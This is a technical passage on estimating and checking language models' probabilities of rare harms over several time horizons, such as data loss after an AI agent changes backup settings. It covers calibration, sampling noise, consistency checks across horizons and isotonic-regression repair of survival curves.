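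Jang and colleagues found that 71.7% of the model's written rationales ended with a conclusion, such as a statement that the patient was likely to die. In those cases the next token only repeats the conclusion, so its probability measures how consistent the model is with its last sentence and no longer reflects the model's earlier uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their judges. When GPT-4o scored texts one at a time, reasoning cut the spread of the score distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. When they used average scores, results were better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

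To address this, Jang and colleagues train a model to write a separate case for each outcome and then give the answer token without stating a verdict first. A prompt can ask for the same layout, though their main results come from trained models. They also tested a simple instruction to weigh the evidence for survival and for death before deciding. When the probability was estimated as the share of ten answers, this instruction reduced gpt-oss-120b's calibration error from 0.236 to 0.205. That is still a large error, so balanced instructions alone don't solve the problem.

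### Rounding hides small hazards

Stated numbers cluster on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were right.

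Risk estimates show the same pattern. When Jang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b without reasoning, seven values accounted for 75% of the death risks it stated. Its token probabilities took 1,375 different values, and the seven most common covered only about 10% of patients.

Rounding to whole percentages matters little at 40%, but it can hide a hazard when the probabilities are close to zero. Suppose the probability of a loss is 0.6% by day 30 and 1.4% by day 90. Both round to 1%, so the hazard between the two dates appears to be zero when it is 0.8%. If the figures are 1.4% and 1.6%, they round to 1% and 2%, and a hazard of 0.2% looks like 1%. At the slow-fault company, whose risk is 0.02% on the first day and 0.5% in the first month, whole percentages would hide most of the curve before the second month.

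You can ask the model for two decimal places, or for the expected number of losses among 10,000 similar companies. Both let it express small differences, but the extra digits may not mean anything. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than the usual 0 to 100, so a finer scale isn't always more informative. For rare harms, though, the 0-to-20 scale's steps of 5 percentage points are too coarse.

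### Sampling noise

The share of "yes" answers has a different problem, which is chance. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, the standard error of the share over n independent runs is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At p = 2% and n = 30, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. There is a 55% chance that all 30 answers are "no", which gives an estimate of zero, and a single "yes" gives 3.3%. Getting the standard error down to 0.5 points takes about 780 runs. More runs only bring the estimate closer to the model's own tendency to say "yes", which may be a poor guide to the real risk.

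Hazards are noisier still, because they depend on the difference between two such figures. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of saying "yes" to a loss by day 30 and a 3% chance for a loss by day 90, with 780 separate runs for each. The standard errors are 0.50 and 0.61 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.50² + 0.61²), or about 0.79 points, while the difference is only 1 point. About one time in ten, the 90-day figure will come out below the 30-day figure, and the curve will show an impossible negative hazard. The same arithmetic applies to the difference between acting and abstaining. Asking about all the dates in the same run can reduce this noise if the errors are positively correlated.

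Sampling stated numbers takes far fewer runs than sampling yes-or-no answers to reach the same precision. In the earlier example, the possible answers of 1, 2, 5 and 10% have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the average of 20 sampled numbers has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Yes-or-no answers need 780 runs to match that. Averaging reduces only the random part of the error. When Yang and colleagues averaged the probabilities from four differently worded prompts, the Brier scores barely improved.

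### Correcting stated numbers with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a standard correction for a model whose probabilities are consistently too extreme or too cautious, if outcomes for similar cases are known. A neural network first calculates an unbounded score, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number τ before this step. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more cautious, and a τ below 1 makes them more extreme.

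A stated probability comes without logits, and many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities either. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, show what goes wrong if one puts the stated probabilities into the softmax function as if they were logits. With two outcomes, every result lands between 27% and 73% before any adjustment, so a 1% risk of a loss turns into 27%. Their solution is to take logarithms of the probabilities first. For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to dividing the log-odds by τ:

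logit(corrected p) = logit(stated p) / τ.

They tested this on three models classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Calibration error fell from 3.7% to 3.1% for Claude 2, from 5.2% to 1.0% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 3.4% to 1.8% for Mixtral. But the best τ was 0.64 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.39 for Mixtral, which would change a stated risk of 1% to 0.08% and 3.5% respectively. Using a τ from another model or task could therefore make a small probability much less accurate.

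The researchers chose τ using thousands of reviews with known labels. Hospital records can supply that many outcomes, but a single company's backup changes yield too few. The program also has to first raise any stated probability of zero to a small minimum, as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does.

### Choosing a readout

For a rare harm, the best starting point is to ask the model to state a probability, with enough decimal places to show small differences between dates. This method targets the right quantity, works on closed services and lets the model reason. For an important decision, repeating the question around 20 times and averaging the answers at each horizon will remove much of the randomness at a modest cost.

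If token probabilities are available, averaging the candidate numbers, weighted by their probabilities, gives a similar figure from a single pass. This works best when the model answers without reasoning first, because reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one number. If the decision needs reasoning, sampling several complete answers is safer.

The weight on "Yes" is most useful for ranking. A company whose agents propose hundreds of configuration changes a day could use it, with one fixed prompt, to decide which changes a person should look at first. The weight shouldn't be used as F(t) in a survival curve unless someone has checked it against outcomes.

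The share of "yes" answers is most useful for harms with a probability in the tens of percent, when there is money for at least 30 runs. It can also be used to check a stated number. If the model's stated risk of losing data is 2% but 12 of 30 answers are "yes", someone should read the reasoning in those 12 runs before the agent touches the backups.

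## Checking that answers for different horizons agree

Suppose someone asks a model about the backup change in five separate chats, each with a different horizon. The model gives a 2% chance of a loss within 1 day, 6% within 7 days, 5% within 30 days, 11% within 90 days and 9% within 365 days. At least two of these numbers must be wrong, and we can tell without waiting a year for the outcome. Each horizon includes the shorter ones, so the chance of a loss can't fall between 7 and 30 days or between 90 and 365 days.

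### Monotonicity

The probability of a loss can't fall as the horizon lengthens. Here it falls twice, from 6% to 5% between days 7 and 30 and from 11% to 9% between days 90 and 365. Converting the answers into interval hazards makes the problem plainer:

| Horizon | F (stated) | S | Hazard since the previous horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 98% | 2.0% |
| 7 days | 6% | 94% | 4.1% |
| 30 days | 5% | 95% | −1.1% |
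| 90 days | 11% | 89% | 6.3% |
| 365 days | 9% | 91% | −2.2% |

A negative hazard would mean that some companies had lost data by day 7 but, by day 30, had never lost it. Comparing neighbouring horizons is enough to show whether a curve falls anywhere, but finding the largest fall requires comparing every pair, because answers of 6, 5 and 4% fall by one point at each step and two points overall.

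The check doesn't show which answer is wrong. The 6% may be too high, the 5% may be too low, or the difference may be due to chance. If single answers have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, as in the earlier example of a stated number, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. A fall of one or two points is then very weak evidence about the model's judgment. Averaging 20 answers at each horizon reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.7 points. Chance could still explain a one-point fall, but it would be an unlikely explanation for a two-point fall.

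Noise causes the most reversals where the true curve is nearly flat. At the old-copy company, where the risks are 5, 5.5 and 6%, single answers will often be in the wrong order even if the model's average answers are perfect. Closely spaced horizons will also produce more reversals than widely spaced ones, so comparing two models' reversal rates is fair only if both models were asked about the same horizons.

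### The chain rule

Suppose the model also gives a 10% chance of a loss between days 30 and 90, given no loss by day 30. Call this hazard h. Then

F(90) = F(30) + (1 − F(30)) × h = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%,

but the model's own answer for day 90 was 11%. The answers for days 30 and 90 rise as they should, so the monotonicity check misses this conflict.

Raising F(90) to 14.5%, lowering the hazard to 6.3%, or lowering F(30) to 1.1% would each remove the inconsistency. But the last change would create a new problem, because it would put the 30-day risk below the 2% for day 1. If this were a real case, I would guess that the hazard is the wrong number. The model's 10% is close to its unconditional answer for day 90, so its answer may not account for the condition "given no loss by day 30".

 

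Splitting an interval is another way to run the same test. If the model gives a hazard of 10% for days 30 to 90 but 7% for each half of that period, its answers disagree, because the halves combine to 1 − 0.93², or 13.5%.

### The same horizon in other words

For a change made at 02:00 on 1 March, "within 30 days", "within 720 hours" and "by 02:00 on 31 March" all describe the same horizon, so the answers should match apart from noise. The wordings have to be exactly equivalent. For example, "within three months" runs to 1 June, which is 92 days, so the answer could correctly be slightly higher than for 90 days.

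Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested rewordings of ten questions about world events. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". Exact rewording is hard. The paper also treats courts "blocking" a set of postal ballot restrictions as equivalent to "striking them down", but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Blocking may therefore be more likely than striking down but can't be less likely, yet Gemini gave 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down.

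One can also ask for the probability of *no* loss within 30 days, which should be 95% if the probability of a loss is 5%. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models on 60 such pairs, asking separately for the chance that something would succeed and the chance that it would fail. For 14 of the models, the two answers added up to between 104% and 117% on average. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they added up to 95% and 92%.

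Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimism. But the sum doesn't show which of the two answers is too high, so a model that overestimates the probability of whatever outcome the question mentions would get the same score as an optimistic model. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, put both success and failure above 50% on average. The scenarios had plausible probabilities between 20 and 80%, and the gap may be different for rare harms. Even so, it would be unwise to compare a curve for acting built from "loss" answers with a curve for abstaining built from "no loss" answers.

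### A different grid

When a prompt lists several horizons, the answer for day 90 shouldn't depend on what else is in the list. One check is to ask again with horizons of 90, 365 and 1,825 days. If the 90-day answer drops from 11% to 4%, the model may be giving a low number to whatever comes first. Listing the horizons in reverse order is another way to test for this. Nobody seems to have measured how much the list of horizons affects language models' harm probabilities.

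Before changing the wording or the grid, it helps to repeat the identical prompt to see how much the answer varies by chance. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements between paraphrases.

### Measuring the size of a disagreement

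A two-point reversal, a 3.5-point conflict with the chain rule and a mismatch between two wordings are hard to compare directly. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts them on one scale by treating the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. Each inconsistency's score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

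In this market, a trader who moves the price of an event from q to p receives log p − log q if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. Either amount can be negative. If the model's probabilities are coherent, no set of trades makes money in every possible outcome.

Now let a be the stated probability of a loss by the earlier date and b the probability by the later date, with a wrongly above b. The trader moves both prices to the same value p, somewhere between them:

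- If the loss happens by the earlier date, both events have happened, and the trader's total is 2 log p − log a − log b.
- If no loss happens by either date, the total is 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log(1 − b).

The best p makes these two totals equal, and the guaranteed profit is then

V = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

Paleka and colleagues derive this formula for two wordings of the same event. With two deadlines, the loss can also occur between the dates, but the trader then earns more than V, so the guarantee still holds. For the fall from 6% to 5%, the trader moves both prices to about 5.5% and V is about 0.0005. For the fall from 11% to 9%, V is about 0.0011.

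Paleka and colleagues count a disagreement as a failure only if V is at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving one party a 50% chance of winning an election and its only rival a 60% chance. Both backup reversals therefore pass easily, and so does the conflict with the chain rule, which scores about 0.003 on their formula for conditional questions.

A cut-off makes sense because, as they point out, an election model isn't worthless just because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. The measure is also stricter near zero, where a gap between 5% and 6% counts about five times as much as one between 50% and 51%. But it still isn't strict enough for rare harms. If the 30-day answer is 5%, the pair doesn't fail until the 7-day answer reaches about 10.2%, and if the 30-day answer is 1%, the 7-day answer can be nearly 4%.

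Their second measure is no stricter in this case. It compares the gap with the chance variation of a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times for each question, and both reversals pass this test too. A set of answers can therefore pass a general cut-off even when two of its five hazards are negative. For a low-risk survival curve, it is better to count every reversal, record its size in percentage points, and compare that size with the variation between repeated answers.

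### How often models fail

Early results were poor. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast 50 quantities, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest, for each of five years between 2025 and 2040. Only the date changed, as it does in questions about different horizons, but the models forecast counts and sports records rather than the probability of an event by a deadline. GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts were strongly inconsistent on 42% of the questions and GPT-4's on 16%.

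The standard for a "strong" violation was lenient here too. Fluri and colleagues scored each set of answers by how well its order matched the order of the years. On that scale, the five backup answers get only half the score needed to count as a strong violation, so the share of questions with at least one reversal could have been much higher than 16%.

Filbry and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between separate and joint questioning. To test monotonicity, they used ten questions with six thresholds each. In one, they asked whether Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on any day in 2026, then below $140, and so on down to $100. A close below $140 is also a close below $150, yet in separate chats Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 90% for $140 and 80% for $150. The events are nested, but the threshold changes while the date stays fixed, so this doesn't test different deadlines.

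Ten pairs of rewordings and ten pairs of opposites brought the total to 30 scenarios for each of three models. When the researchers asked the related questions in separate chats, the violation rate exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions one after another in a single chat, so that the model had its earlier answers in context, violations fell to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Both figures pool the three rules, so they aren't rates for monotonicity alone.

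Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure, even when the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 101%. Some of the failures in separate chats must be ordinary randomness. They also listed the thresholds from easiest to hardest, so a model in a single chat could pass the monotonicity test just by never going above its previous answer. They think the models can apply the rules of probability but don't carry one set of beliefs from chat to chat. That fits the results, though the sample is small and none of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026.

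Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately and checked whether the answers were consistent with implications and the chain rule, among other rules. The implications could be of any kind, such as that an epidemic with more than 15 infections per 100,000 people is also one with more than 10. They don't report separate results for deadlines. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the implication check in 27% of cases on questions from forecasting platforms and 18% on questions based on news articles. It failed the chain-rule check in 41% and 66% of cases, respectively. On a set of questions about events up to 2028, GPT-4o with reasoning failed 7% of the implication checks and 66% of the chain-rule checks.

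Part of this difference comes from the rules themselves, because two random numbers will satisfy an inequality half the time, while three will almost never satisfy an equation. Still, a rising curve for the backups is no reason to expect the conditional answers to agree with it.

Models also made many reversals in a different kind of test. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models scenarios in which the evidence grew stronger over four steps, so the probability of the outcome should have kept moving in one direction. The models got the direction wrong in 27 to 47% of cases, but they rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone in only 0 to 10% of cases.

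The four steps describe different situations, not deadlines or nested events, and the expected direction of change depends on what the evidence means, not on the laws of probability. A pair of deadlines is logically closer to the "A and B" test, where the models did well. The evidence test is more relevant to other comparisons, such as whether the stated risk of data loss falls when the prompt changes monthly backup checks to weekly ones.

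Yang and colleagues are more positive and list "consistent prediction confidence" among the strengths of current models. In their benchmark, Prophet Arena, a model forecasts every market in an event, about 53 on average. Their example events are which team will win a basketball championship and which people President Trump will meet in 2025, so the markets within each differ by team or person, not by deadline. The models also receive current market prices, which nobody can supply for the backups. Traders have a financial reason to keep those prices consistent, so a model can get much of its consistency by staying close to them.

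The evidence on deadlines is therefore mostly indirect. Models might do better with deadlines than with share prices, because "within 30 days" obviously includes "within 7 days". They might also do worse, because the probabilities of a rare harm at neighbouring horizons are so close that a little noise can reverse their order.

### Whether coherence predicts accuracy

Coherence would be very useful if it predicted accuracy, because we can check it on the day the model answers. Paleka and colleagues tested for this link using forecasters, each of which was a language model with a particular prompt. They compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score, on questions that had resolved by September 2024. In the table, a positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

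| Predictor of the Brier score | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule over three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Two wordings of one event | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The chain rule check predicts forecasting accuracy well on both sets of questions. The implication check, the closest of these to monotonicity, predicts it slightly less well than the general knowledge exam, which involves no forecasts. So if one model's curves rise more reliably than another's, that is only weak evidence that its probabilities are better.

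Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes several of their checks, including those for reworded and opposite questions. That forecaster would fail the chain rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Similarly, a model that gives 3% for every horizon has a monotone curve. But if it also gives 3% for days 30 to 90 given no loss by day 30, the chain rule implies 5.9% by day 90, not the 3% it gave. A model can't easily pass the chain-rule check without distinguishing between the questions.

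Even the correlation of 0.92 calls for caution, because it comes from fewer than 15 forecasters, several of which use the same underlying model. Paleka and colleagues say that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. It also compares different forecasters, so it doesn't show that a single model's coherent curves are more accurate than its incoherent ones, which is what a reviewer with one curve for one backup change would want to know.

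Making a model more consistent on one check can make it less consistent on others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for opposites, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule, which links two conditional probabilities. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove inconsistencies and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

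### Why a smooth curve proves little

If the model gives all five horizons in one answer, it might write 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12%. These numbers look much better than the raw answers from separate chats and are easier to use. But the 6% is already in the text when the model writes the 9%, so it can produce a consistent curve just by making each number higher than the last. It could write the same five numbers for almost any risky change to a computer system. An early mistake can also spread. If the 2% should have been 8%, every later number may be too low, and the curve will still be smooth.

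Asking about all the horizons in one chat may prompt the model to think about when the losses would happen, which it has less reason to do when a chat mentions only day 90. A sensible approach is to take the curve from a joint answer and test it with separate chats. If repeated separate answers average about 8% at every horizon, the joint answer's rise from 2% to 12% appears only when the model sees the horizons together. Someone should then read the model's reasoning to check whether it justifies the timing. The conditional question about days 30 to 90 also belongs in a separate chat, where the model can't calculate the answer from the curve it has just written.

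The most informative test is to change the facts in a way that should change the shape of the curve. Most of the one-year risk should appear on the first day at the old-copy company, but almost none of it should at the slow-fault company. If the model gives the same gradually rising curve for both, the curve contains no information about timing, even if it passes the other checks.

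## Making the curve monotone

In five separate chats about the change to the backups, the model in the last section's example put the probability of a loss by days 1, 7, 30, 90 and 365 at 2, 6, 5, 11 and 9%. These answers fall twice, so they can't form a survival curve, because the probability of a loss by one day can't be lower than the probability by an earlier day. One way to get a valid curve is to ask about all the horizons at once and tell the model this rule. Another is to ask for different numbers, such as hazards, that always combine into a valid curve. The third is to keep the answers and adjust them arithmetically so that they never fall.

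### Asking about every horizon at once

The prompt can list all five horizons and add a sentence such as "A loss within 7 days is also a loss within 30 days, so your probabilities must not decrease." Filbry and colleagues found that models mostly follow this rule when they can see their earlier answers. The instruction doesn't guarantee this, so a program still has to check every reply.

Joint answers are also easy to average. If each of 20 replies is monotone, their average is too, so it needs no repair. Averages of answers from separate chats can still be out of order.

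The extra sentence may make a model more likely to write a rising list without estimating when losses would happen, which is the problem described in the last section.

### Asking for hazards

Hazards always combine into a valid curve, but the one-year figure depends on all of them, so errors in the same direction compound. Suppose the true hazard is 1% a month, which gives an 11.4% chance of a loss within a year. If the model estimates 1.5% every month, the result is 16.6%, and if it estimates 2%, the result is 21.5%. Random errors partly cancel, so independent errors of half a point in each month would put the yearly figure off by only about 1.6 points.

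Rounding often biases the estimate upward. A model that never answers below 1% for any interval will give a one-year risk of at least 4.9% with five intervals, 41% with 52 weekly intervals and 97% with 365 daily ones. Misreading the condition is as serious a problem. If the model ignores "given no loss so far" and gives its usual cumulative answers of 2, 6, 5, 11 and 9%, treating them as hazards gives a one-year risk of 29%.

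*Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) measured a similar effect in models that learn from recorded outcomes. The paper tested general-purpose networks that make predictions from a table of examples on 54 datasets. When a network called TabPFN predicted hazards, its integrated Brier score (the squared error averaged over time) rose from 0.155 with 5 intervals to 0.213 with 20. When it predicted cumulative probabilities directly, the score rose only from 0.161 to 0.171. A correction based on outcomes removed the problem, but a zero-shot judge has no outcomes to correct with, so asking for a few wide intervals is safer than asking for many narrow ones.

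### Asking for the parameters of a curve

A formula can also guarantee monotonicity. The Weibull curve, a standard choice in reliability work, is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

The scale λ is the time at which F reaches 63%. The shape k determines whether the hazard falls over time (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). F rises for any positive λ and k.

Asking a model for λ is a bad idea when the harm is rare. A curve with a 5% risk by day 30 and 10% by day 365 has a λ of about 900,000 days, or roughly 2,500 years, and it's hard to see how a model would arrive at that number. It is easier to ask for the two probabilities and calculate the parameters. With H = −ln(1 − F) at each date,

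k = ln(H₂/H₁) / ln(t₂/t₁) = ln(0.1054/0.0513) / ln(365/30) = 0.29.

The full curve is then 1.9, 3.3, 5, 6.8 and 10%. The model only has to make the second probability higher than the first.

In exchange, one has to assume a shape. A Weibull hazard can't fall steeply and then level off. If a company faced both dangers from the first section, old files that exist only in backups and slow faults in the live database, its risk would be 5.0% by day 1, 6.0% by day 30 and 11.6% by day 365. A Weibull curve through the first and last points gives 8.2% by day 30, which is more than a third too high. *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression (S-IDR)* (Bladt, Henzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the assumptions behind classic survival models often fail, particularly in medical studies. Every Weibull curve also eventually climbs to 100%, so using the formula far beyond the last horizon requires a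 third parameter, the probability that the harm ever happens.

### Three ways to repair the answers

**The running maximum** replaces each answer with the highest answer so far. The 5% for day 30 becomes 6%, and the 9% for day 365 becomes 11%.

**Sorting** puts the five numbers in ascending order and assigns them to the horizons in turn.

**Isotonic regression** finds the monotone list with the smallest total squared distance from the answers. The usual method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which works from left to right and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. With equal weights, it handles the backup answers as follows:

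1. Start with 2 and add 6. They are in order, so keep both.
2. Add 5. It is below 6, so replace both with their average, 5.5. This is still above 2, so go on.
3. Add 11, which is in order.
4. Add 9. It is below 11, so replace both with 10. This is above 5.5, so stop.

If a new average falls below the value before it, the algorithm merges that value too. For example, with answers of 5%, 6% and 1%, it first replaces 6% and 1% with their average, 3.5%. That is below 5%, so it replaces all three answers with their average, 4%.

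| Horizon | Raw answer | Running maximum | Sorting | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 7 days | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 30 days | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5.5% |
| 90 days | 11% | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| 365 days | 9% | 11% | 11% | 10% |

The running maximum can only raise answers, so it turns random noise into an upward bias. Suppose the true risk is 5% at every horizon and single answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as in the earlier example. The running maximum will then average about 7.6% at the fifth horizon. A cautious reviewer may prefer to overestimate the risk, but should know about the bias.

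When the reversals are small, the choice of repair hardly matters. Kim and colleagues compared the running maximum with isotonic regression on curves from three models that predicted each horizon separately. Reversals became more common on finer grids. For XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, 4.7% of curves had a reversal with 5 intervals and 38.6% with 20. But the reversals averaged about one percentage point, and the two repairs gave nearly identical ranking and accuracy. A language model's separate answers may contain much larger reversals, and nobody seems to have compared the repairs on those.

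All three repairs keep the 2% for day 1, because it doesn't conflict with the other answers. But whatever made those answers unreliable may have affected this one too. *Nonnegativity Shapes Predictive Uncertainty* (Li, 2026) makes a similar point about forecasts of quantities like rainfall, where replacing impossible negative values with zero leaves the rest of the forecast unchanged.

### Flat stretches

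The repaired curves look reasonable until one calculates their hazards:

| Interval | Raw answers | Running maximum | Sorting | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Day 1 to 7 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Day 7 to 30 | −1.1% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Day 30 to 90 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Day 90 to 365 | −2.2% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |

The running maximum and isotonic regression both give a hazard of exactly zero for days 7 to 30 and days 90 to 365. These zeros come from the repair, not from any answer in which the model ruled out a loss in those periods, and they can mislead people. A manager deciding on day 90 whether to restore the old setting would conclude from either curve that doing so has no benefit.

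Sorting avoids the zeros here, but its hazards are no better founded. The last interval gets a hazard of 2.2% only because the model's answers for days 90 and 365 were two points apart in the wrong order, and a larger gap in the wrong order would have produced a larger hazard.

The simplest solution is to report hazards over wider intervals. The isotonic curve gives 3.6% for days 1 to 30 and 4.8% for days 30 to 365, and neither figure depends on how the risk is spread within its interval. Another option is to smooth the curve. The Weibull curve above, for instance, has a hazard of 3.4% for days 90 to 365. That number is plausible, but anyone who reports it should say that it comes from the assumed shape.

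Weights are useful when some answers are more reliable than others. If the 6% is the average of 20 replies and the 5% is the average of 5, weighting by the number of replies gives a pooled value of 5.8% instead of 5.5%. The weighted curve still has flat stretches.

### What isotonic regression guarantees

Yang and Barber (2017), in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*, explain that applying isotonic regression to two lists of numbers can't move them further apart in squared distance. A true curve for F never falls, so isotonic regression leaves it unchanged. It follows that

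Σ (repaired − true)² ≤ Σ (raw − true)².

For example, if the true risks are 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12%, isotonic regression reduces the total squared error from 28 to 15.5. Yang and Barber prove that the same holds for the total absolute error and the largest single error, which here fall from 10 to 8 points and from 3 to 2.5 points. Individual answers can still get worse. The repair moves the answer for day 30 from 5%, which was exactly right, to 5.5%.

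Sorting can't increase the total squared error either, because swapping two reversed answers never takes the pair further from a rising curve. The running maximum can increase it. If the true risks are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6%, and the model gets them all right except day 1, for which it answers 10%, the running maximum gives 10% at every horizon. This raises the total squared error from 64 to 190, whereas isotonic regression reduces it to 21.

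The guarantee also applies to the actual outcomes. If the company loses data on day 60, the outcomes at the five horizons are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which never fall. Isotonic regression therefore can't increase the total squared error for any company, whenever the loss occurs. But the improvement may be tiny. A formula in *The monotone part of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026) implies that if no loss occurs all year, the improvement equals the squared distance between the original and repaired answers. For the backups, the total squared error falls from 0.0267 to 0.0265, about 1%.

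All this assumes that the five answers concern the same event. If the model took "loss" to mean any missing file in one chat and a permanent loss in another, the answers are estimates of different curves.

### Bias and calibration

Isotonic regression can't remove an overall bias, because each pooled value is the average of the answers it replaces. The five backup answers average 6.6% both before and after the repair. If the model's answers are all too high by a factor of two, the repaired curve will be too high by about the same factor.

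The repair can also damage calibration. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) proves this for the related problem of forecasting several quantiles of an unknown number, such as next week's Covid deaths. A method that calibrated each quantile separately put some of them in the wrong order at 87% of time steps on average. Sorting the quantiles or applying isotonic regression fixes the order but can undo the calibration, because it changes the calibrated values.

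The same thing can happen with horizons. Suppose a model assesses three equally large groups of changes:

| Group | Answers for 7 and 30 days | Share with a loss by then | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6%, 5% | 4%, 4% | 5.5%, 5.5% |
| B | 6%, 20% | 8%, 20% | 6%, 20% |
| C | 1%, 5% | 1%, 6% | 1%, 5% |

The raw answers are perfectly calibrated at each horizon. Groups A and B have a 7-day answer of 6%, and 6% of their combined changes led to a loss within 7 days. Groups A and C have a 30-day answer of 5%, and 5% of their combined changes led to a loss within 30 days. After the repair, only group B still has a 7-day answer of 6%, and its actual rate is 8%. Group A's answers are now 5.5%, but its actual rate is 4%. The repair brought group A's answers closer to the truth overall, as the guarantee requires, but the answers are no longer calibrated at either horizon.

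Isotonic regression is also used for a separate purpose, calibrating forecasts. An analyst collects past forecasts and their outcomes, then fits a rising function from the forecast to the observed frequency. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that the calibration error shrinks as the number of outcomes grows, but halving the paper's bound on that error takes roughly 64 times as many outcomes. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) similarly uses outcome data to correct whole survival curves. Repairing five answers about a single backup change uses no outcome data, so it can't calibrate them.

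### ArbitrageForecaster

If contradictions are a sign of poor judgment, removing them might improve forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a system that takes a question, writes a related one such as its opposite, and asks a model both. It then replaces the original answer with the price that the trader from the last section would set to exploit the contradiction. For two wordings of the same question, that price is the average of the two answers in log-odds. The system can also repeat the process on the repaired answers.

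The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on questions based on news articles, after four rounds of repair. Each percentage is the share of checks that failed.

| Measure | No repair | Repair using opposites | Repair using rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 43% | 9% | 44% |
| Rewordings | 27% | 17% | 3% |
| Implication | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| "A and B" | 20% | 65% | 12% |
| Chain rule | 88% | 96% | 95% |
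| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 |

Each version became much better at the check it was designed for. The version that used opposites became less accurate and much worse at the "A and B" check. The version that used rewordings became slightly more accurate, perhaps because it averages several answers. When Paleka and colleagues combined the two, the Brier score was 0.202. They conclude that neither accuracy nor performance on the other checks reliably improved.

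The model failed the implication check, the one closest to monotonicity, less often in both versions, but its accuracy improved in one and worsened in the other. So a drop in the number of reversals is poor evidence that a model's risk estimates have improved. The experiment used one small model from 2024 and didn't involve deadlines, but it's the most direct test available.

Repairing answers in pairs also doesn't guarantee coherence. If three wordings of a question get 50, 60 and 70%, averaging the first with the second and the second with the third gives about 55 and 65%, which still differ. Isotonic regression avoids this problem because it adjusts all the horizons together.

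### When to repair and when to ask again

For the backups, I would use the following procedure:

1. Take the curve from joint answers, with the rule stated in the prompt, and average about 20 replies.
2. Test it against averages from separate chats, and use it if the two broadly agree.
3. If only separate answers are available and their averages fall slightly, apply isotonic regression, with weights if some averages are more reliable than others.
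4. Keep the raw replies with the repaired curve, along with a note of the method. Without them, nobody can tell whether a flat stretch came from the model or from the repair.
5. Calculate hazards only over intervals that don't begin or end inside a flat stretch.

The curve for abstaining also needs to be made monotone, but the difference between the two curves should not be, because it can correctly fall over time. If a damaged archive would fail within the year anyway and the change only makes it fail sooner, the added risk may be 4 percentage points at day 30 and zero at day 365.

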